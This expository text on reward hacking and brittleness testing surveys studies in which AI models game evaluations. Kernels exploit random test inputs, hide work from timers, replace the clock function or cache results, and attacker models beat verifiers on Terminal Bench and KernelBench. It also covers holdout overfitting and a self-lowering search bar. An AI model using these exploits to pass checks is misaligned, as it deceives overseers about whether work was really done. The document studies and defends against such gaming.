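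The test used a 32,768 × 32,768 table of independent random numbers. The two calculations give almost the same result when averaged over a billion such entries. Multiplying the numbers by 3, 0.01 or −1 doesn't reveal the exploit, because they remain independent. The exploit passes all four tests, and a tester would need inputs with some structure to expose it.

Two other kernels relied on similar regularities. One replaced a calculated length with a constant that is correct unless one of 32 groups is empty, which never occurred with random inputs. The other started a neural network from zeros, whereas the original starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the starting point made almost no difference, and the kernel gained only 2% in speed, so this is a borderline case.

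The fourth kernel computes the running product of a row of 32,768 numbers and stops when the product becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. With the test inputs, this happens within about 150 steps. Contrary to one judging model's verdict, the kernel is also correct for larger numbers, because it stops only if the product reaches zero, and every later product of finite numbers is then zero too. The output is wrong only when an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. The speedup of 4.3 times does depend on the inputs, and would shrink if the numbers were close to 1.

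Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions to hide the test inputs and their exact dimensions from the models, and the newly written kernels no longer contained these exploits. This makes the exploits harder to find, but the four tests would still accept them. A model that received feedback from the tests over many attempts might find them again.

In three further problems, changing the inputs could not have made a difference because the calculations cancel out and the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, up to 235 times as fast as PyTorch. The answer is correct, and the fault lies in the problem, just as the fault in the boat race lay in its scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues found these cases by running the PyTorch versions with several seeds on all four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed, then excluded the three problems.

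### Exploits that falsify the time

A kernel can also give the right answer and still cheat, because its score depends on its measured running time. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran a system of coding agents on 235 kernel problems taken from recent AI models and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for gaming the evaluation. The table lists several of the methods they observed, what each relies on and how the benchmark defends against it.

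| Exploit | What it relies on | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work on a thread or queue that the timer doesn't cover | The timer's limited view | Count threads and forbid extra queues |
| Storing the first result and returning it in later runs | The same inputs at the same memory address | Copy the inputs to a new address before every run |
| Returning an object that does its calculation only when something is compared with it | A comparison outside the timed part | Accept only ordinary output objects |
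| Skipping the calculation after the first successful check | A single check of correctness | Check several times with new random inputs |
| Replacing the function that reads the clock | Access to the evaluation's own code | Confirm that the function is still the original |
| Calculating with fewer digits | A generous margin of error | Narrow the margin |

Only the last of these depends much on the input values, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The others would work just as well with negative inputs. New inputs, whatever their values, do help against a stored result or a skipped calculation, as long as they change between runs and something checks the later outputs.

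One submission used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations for later replay. The program did the calculation while setting up the recording, which produced the correct output, but the recording itself was empty. The timed replays therefore did nothing and finished almost instantly. This may have begun as a bug, because the agent had used a programming tool that did not account for the recording, but the effect on the evaluation was the same either way.

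These defences either perturb the measuring apparatus, for example by using a new memory address, or check it directly. Lin and colleagues also have a language model read every submission before it runs, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

### Attackers and repairs

The number of exploits a verifier appears to have depends on which model searches for them. Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task asks a model to fix a reported bug, and the project's own tests check the fix. He had a model write fixes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the correct fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently in 22.4% of the tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

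Some of these differences are harmless, since a bug report rarely determines everything a program should do. If we count only differences on inputs that the report mentions, the rates are 8.2% and 21.8%, so the stronger attacker still finds more than twice as many with the same tests.

Adding tests can block exploits, but a carelessly written test can also reject legitimate solutions. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits it had seen, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct fix. He could discard them because he had a correct fix to run them on.

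Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated both the attacks on verifiers and the repairs. Their main experiment used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. They first moved each verifier into a separate environment and copied in only the agent's output files, so the agent could no longer tamper with the verifier directly. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then played both attacker and fixer. The attacker read the verifier's source code and tried to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeded, the fixer changed the verifier and the attacker tried again on the new version.

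Each repair had to pass three checks. A model reviewed the change, a collection of known honest solutions had to keep passing, and a model without access to the source or a reference solution had to solve the task afresh. Without these checks, the final verifiers accepted 71.2% of a stronger model's honest attempts, down from 91.2%. They were also slightly harder to attack, but largely because they rejected more solutions of every kind.

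The stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the repairs, attacked the verifiers at several stages, with three attempts per task. In one condition it received descriptions of eight published exploits, in another it received the verifier's source code, and in a third it received neither. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded and the share of individual honest attempts that passed.

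| Stage | No help | Published exploits | Source code visible | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 87.3% | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 47.1% | 27.5% | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 28.4% | 14.7% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 19.6% | 9.8% | 79.4% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 18.6% | 9.8% | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 17.6% | 6.9% | 71.6% | 91.2% |

The published exploits almost completely stopped working. A designer who tested only with these exploits would find 6.9% of the final verifiers exploitable, but an attacker who could read the source code still beat 71.6%. The share of the attacker's attempts that succeeded fell from 96.1% after separation to 63.1% at the end.

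Fifteen rounds of repair did not make all the verifiers secure. With the source code visible, the first two rounds protected 15 more tasks, the next three protected 5, the next five protected 5, and the last five protected 3. At that final pace, which was still falling, the remaining 73 tasks would take about 120 more rounds. Each task had three attempts, so a change of three tasks could be partly due to chance. Without help, the success rate hardly moved after round 5.

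The curve can flatten while many exploits remain, because the process stops before round 15 if Luna, the attacker, fails three times in a row on a repaired verifier. When Luna could not read the verifier's source code, its search was weaker and left more exploits in place. Opus 5, with the code visible, later succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full procedure.

The attackers had instructions to cheat, and Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the repaired verifiers. Their figures therefore show how many exploits capable attackers can find when they try. A model in ordinary training might find fewer, or it might find different ones over thousands of steps. The study also used only tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rates don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole.

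The researchers repeated the procedure on 53 KernelBench problems with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and published the full sequence of attacks and repairs for a kernel that calculates averages. The first attack overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After a repair, the second attack read the saved answers and returned them, and the third altered the program that produced those answers. After the fixer protected that program, the attacker returned correct results during the check and zeros during the timing.

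The fixer then checked the output of every timed run. But all the timed runs used the same input, so the attacker calculated the result once and stored it. The fifth repair supplied a new input for every run. Three further attacks failed, and the process stopped with the status "robust". Opus 5 later beat the repaired verifier by moving the calculation from the graphics chip to the main processor, because the evaluation timed only the graphics chip. Across all 53 problems, Opus 5 could still beat 88.7% of the final verifiers when it had their source code, compared with 98.1% before the repairs.

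## What a passed brittleness test still shows

The repaired verifier for the averaging kernel was already rated "robust" when a stronger model beat it. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a result needs to know what passing the test is evidence for.

A pass can show that a solution keeps its score under conditions like the tested ones. If the tester draws new conditions after the solution is final, this holds regardless of how the solution was produced. For example, a controller that succeeds in 300 of 300 new trials has a failure rate below 1% over the range of conditions sampled, with 95% confidence. A pass is also supposed to be evidence that the solution is not an exploit, but this evidence is weaker after selection for passing, because most of the exploits that remain are invariant to the perturbations and pass too.

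### Perturbations as a holdout set

Machine-learning developers usually keep some data, called a holdout set, out of training and use it to estimate how well the finished system will do on new data. A set of perturbations works the same way, since the tester tries a sample of conditions and draws a conclusion about the whole range. Both estimates are reliable only if nobody used the sample to choose the solution.

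Suppose a holdout set contains 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so every program is right half the time on average. One designer writes 501 programs that guess at random, scores them all and reports the best. Another scores the same programs, reverses the answers of each one that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 501. The table gives the expected results.

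| Programs | Best of a list fixed in advance | Vote built after seeing the scores | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 51.5% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 2,001 | 51.7% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 8,001 | 51.9% | 76.2% | 50% |

The vote does so well because each program, after any reversal, is right on slightly more than half of these particular questions, and voting adds up the small advantages. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives general bounds on the error of the estimates. The error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen independently of the $n$ test examples, but it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the designer chooses models after seeing earlier results.

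Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the same effect in a more ordinary procedure. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. A simulated analyst kept measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in each. About 500 measurements meet these conditions by chance. A classifier built from 500 of them had a reported accuracy of over 63% on both sets, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

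### Limiting what each test reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each candidate, it compares the average scores on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

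Let $m$ be the number of candidates, $B$ the budget, $\tau$ the largest acceptable error and $\beta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The main theorem says that the required size of the holdout set is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \times \min\left\{B,\; \sqrt{B \,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The first factor is the holdout size that $m$ tests fixed in advance would need, and the second is how many times larger the holdout set must be when candidates are chosen along the way. With 1,000 candidates, $\tau$ and $\beta$ of 0.05 and a budget of 100, the second factor is about 23. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit must grow more slowly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal for the same problem, puts that limit at roughly the square of the holdout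 set's size.

A simpler method by Dwork and colleagues returns only "passed" or "failed", and shows why failures, rather than passes, use up a test. Suppose a designer has received a sequence of 100 answers, at most two of them failures. There are only 5,051 such sequences, and each leads the designer to one particular next candidate. If the holdout set has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the designer about any given candidate, the chance that it misleads about the next one is at most 5,051 in a million, or about 0.5%. Without the limit on failures, there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences, which is too many for the bound to be useful.

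When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-data experiment with Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second data set, where 20 measurements carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used less protective settings than the proof requires, because the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

For brittleness tests, this suggests keeping some conditions hidden and revealing only whether a solution does much worse on them than on the conditions used for selection. But the guarantee covers only new conditions from the same range. The program that returned its input in place of ReLU would pass Thresholdout indefinitely, because the hidden inputs would also be between 0 and 1, where it gives the right answer. Limiting what the test reveals prevents solutions from adapting to the sample, so it doesn't stop an invariant exploit, which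 works whatever the sample is.

### Two benchmarks and 120 competitions

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a decade of repeated selection had made the most popular image-recognition benchmarks worthless. It used new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built with the original sources and procedures. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

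These drops were generally smaller for later models. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

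Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only images that nearly all human labellers had matched to the category, average ImageNet accuracy was 2 points above the original figure instead of 12 below it. But they can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's score by the same amount.

One of the CIFAR-10 networks was adversarially trained. It lay almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its robustness to small pixel changes gave it no extra protection against an unplanned change in how people picked the pictures.

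Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where participants submit predictions. Kaggle typically splits each test set at random into a public part, on which participants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. The largest competition they examined closely had more than 35,000 submissions, yet public and private accuracy stayed nearly equal.

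The top tenth of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, usually less than a percentage point. The large gaps came from competitions with very small test sets (one had 90 public examples) or splits that weren't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. Few physical brittleness tests include close to that many trials.

### Why an optimizer can wear out a test faster

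The similarity between the models partly explains these results. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A test set that is representative for one model is therefore probably representative for similar models. Similarity also stayed high in two automated searches on CIFAR-10, one over training settings and one over network designs, so the narrowness of the search protects a test set more than human involvement does.

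Recht and colleagues mention two other possible reasons and say that their data hardly favours either. One is that researchers tend to react only to results that beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test. The other is that they choose among networks produced by ordinary training on a separate data set, so the test's results don't shape the networks directly. Nobody in this process constructs a solution out of the test's own answers, as the voting designer did.

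An optimizer rewarded by the test comes much closer to doing that. The hide-and-seek agents played about 380 million games before box surfing appeared, and training kept adjusting them based on the results. The incentives also differ, because a Kaggle participant who exploits the public part of the test data gains nothing if the private part decides the prize, while an agent in training has no private part.

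The replications were also limited in what they could find, because Kaggle's public and private examples usually come from the same source, and Recht and colleagues copied the original source as closely as they could. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them would do well on both the old and the new images. The studies are therefore good evidence that ordinary research overfits to a large test sample slowly, but they provide almost no evidence about exploits that work throughout the range the sample comes from.

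### A correction inside the search loop

If the loss of evidence is predictable, a search could apply a stricter standard as it goes. Gençay (2026) tried this in *Can a search hold its own bar?* with language models that design trading strategies. The model proposes a strategy, a program simulates it on past prices, and the model revises it. Each strategy gets a Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. After a hundred attempts, the best ratio will look good even if no strategy works, so analysts normally correct it after the search.

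Gençay moved the correction into the loop. A candidate has to beat a bar,

$$B = \sqrt{V} \times K(N)$$

where $V$ is the variance of all the scores so far, $N$ is the number of trials, and $K(N)$ is how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of $N$ random draws typically lands. The bar estimates the best score that luck alone would produce.

A search can lower this bar by adding mediocre candidates. Suppose it has run 30 trials whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. $K(30)$ is 2.07, so the bar is 1.04. If it then adds 30 trials that all score exactly the average, $K$ rises to 2.35 but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, and the bar drops to 0.82. An unchanged strategy with a ratio of 0.9 would now clear the bar.

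Gençay tested two hardened versions. One sets a minimum for the variance, which in this example would stop the fall almost exactly where it ended. The other never lowers the bar. He also rejected exact duplicates before scoring them.

To test the defences, he replayed twelve recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average candidates into each.

| Bar | Median change during the insertion | Searches with a strategy accepted afterwards |
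|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| With minimum variance | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Never falls | No fall in any search | 1 of 12 |

The exploit is therefore real, and the hardened bars contained most of it. But a script inserted the candidates, and there is only weak evidence that a language model would do this unprompted. When GPT-4.1 could see the plain bar and its own accounts, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% with a bar that couldn't fall. Each condition had three searches, and the difference disappears under a looser definition of a near-duplicate.

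In live use, 36 of the 37 searches with the correction ended with "no certifiable discovery", while all 16 without it reported a strategy. On later market data that no search had used, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy, including the one accepted with the correction, contained zero. So the correction changed what the system reported but not what it found. However, these intervals were wide, and no search had a strategy known to work among its options, so the experiment can't show how often the correction rejects good strategies.

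One rule stopped the search once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. This happened after 8 or 9 trials. In the replays, the rule stopped every search before it reached the inserted candidates.

The searches were also less varied than their length suggests. About 100 candidates amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones, much as Kohli's nine judges amounted to about two votes. If the bar used this smaller number, it would be easier to lower, because near-duplicates would reduce both $V$ and the effective number of trials. Gençay therefore calculated the effective number only after the searches had ended.

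Like Thresholdout, this bar corrects for luck. If the simulation assumed that buying a share never moves its price, every backtest would contain the same error, and a strategy that relied on it could clear any such bar.

### Checks from outside the loop

To get evidence about invariant exploits, a designer has to change or measure something that the selection process did not. The four main ways to do this detect different things.

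| Check | What it can detect | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of perturbation kept out of the loop | Reliance on whatever that kind changes | Training can't use it to improve the solution | Whatever it also leaves constant |
| Another simulator, or physical hardware | Errors in one simulator's structure | Building it, and slow trials | Errors that both share, and faults in the scoring rule |
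| An outside measure of true quality | Faults in the scoring rule, as well as accidents | Expert time | Errors in the measure, and failures too rare to show up |
| An explanation of how the solution works | Exploits that no available test triggers | Skilled analysis, where it is possible at all | A wrong or incomplete explanation |

A held-out kind of perturbation is useful only if it changes something that the others kept fixed. For the ReLU program, this meant using negative numbers. Holding out a perturbation makes the solution somewhat less robust. For example, simulated hoppers trained with a fixed mass coped with a narrower range of masses than those trained with varying mass. Once a designer sees a failure and changes the training to fix it, that kind of perturbation has become part of the optimization loop, and the next solution needs a different check. Information about the held-out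 perturbation can also leak without any selection, as when Gallego's task descriptions mentioned the held-out configuration.

Testing designs with a different model, or on physical hardware, can expose errors that no parameter in the original simulator controls. Perturbing Flynn's simulators couldn't add the missing burden on a cell's growth, but re-scoring the leading designs with a more detailed model removed most of the shortfall. Physical hardware is slow, but a final check needs far fewer trials than training does. Jakobi estimated that evolving the T-maze controller on a real robot would take 17 months, and checked the finished controller in 60 runs. Hardware also has fixed features, such as the lighting around the Sussex gantry or the quirks of Thompson's chip, so it helps to test on more than one machine and in more than one room. Hardware tests can't correct a flawed scoring rule,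 because a tall body that falls over also covers ground in a real laboratory.

Only an outside measure of true quality addresses that problem directly, and it is often the most expensive of the four. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes creating one for 15 environments. Five experts proposed definitions of the true objective and revised them over three rounds until at least 80% agreed. Three specialists then labelled about a seventh of the 15,247 episodes. Expert labels for the rest would have cost too much, so six automatic detectors were used instead, and an episode was flagged if at least three of them agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular.

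People's judgements also contain errors. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. An outside measure also stops being independent once anyone selects on it, so the experts' labels become another proxy score if they are used as the reward.

When someone can read the solution, as with a short program, an explanation of how it works can be the most informative check. Reading the code exposed kernels that had passed tests with inputs of every sign and scale. Testers can also use an explanation to decide what to perturb next, as with the kernel that read its targets by row instead of by column. But explanations need testing too. One of the language models that read the kernels was wrong about why the running-product kernel was at fault. A large neural network may have nothing comparable to read, and if training rewards explanations that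 sound legitimate, it selects for them whether or not they are true.

Which check to use depends on the suspected fault. If the designer worries mainly about quirks of the simulator, a second simulator or a few dozen physical trials are probably more useful than widening the parameter ranges further. If the scoring rule itself might be wrong, the designer needs to look at something other than the score, even if only by having a person watch 20 recordings.

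### What to report with the result

Readers can't judge what a passed test shows without knowing how the test was used. The following table is an invented report on a walking controller, with a hand-written controller for comparison.

| What varied | Role | New controller | Hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step, 8–12 ms | Random in every training episode | 15.1 m | 11.0 m |
| Friction, ±30% | Random in every training episode | 14.8 m | 10.8 m |
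| Motor delay, 0–20 ms | Used to choose 1 of 12 trained controllers | 14.6 m | 10.5 m |
| Leg mass, ±20% | Held out; 300 trials after the choice was final | 13.9 m, no falls | 10.1 m, no falls |
| Physics engine | Held out; 50 trials with a second engine | 12.7 m | 9.2 m |
| Slope of the ground | Never varied | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scoring rule | Never varied; one person watched 20 recordings | Walked in all 20 | Walked in all 20 |

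The first three rows show that the search found a controller that passes the tests used to select it, which is weak evidence that the controller doesn't rely on an exploit. The motor delay belongs with these rows because the designers used it to choose which controller to keep, even though no training episode included it. Most of the evidence against an exploit of the simulator comes from the rows for leg mass and the second engine, and most of the evidence against a fault in the scoring rule comes from the recordings.

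The comparison column helps to interpret a drop. Recht and colleagues divide the difference between an old and a new test score into adaptation to the old test, a real difference between the two sets of conditions, and chance. Results from a single solution can't separate the first two. Here both controllers lose about a sixth of their distance in the second engine, which suggests that walking is harder there. If the new controller had dropped to 3 metres while the other stayed at 9, an exploit would be the more likely explanation.

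The report should also state how often the designers looked at each held-out result and what they did next. If two earlier controllers failed the leg-mass test and the designers went back to training, the 300 clean trials still measure how the final controller copes with different leg masses, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on an exploit. The same applies if a language model wrote the solution and the model's instructions described the test.

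Gençay's study is a useful model. He fixed the parameters, comparisons and decision rules before the first run and dated the few later changes. His main outcome measure, performance on later market data, didn't depend on the standard he was testing. He published the record of every run, so anyone can recalculate every decision in the loop, including in searches that found nothing.
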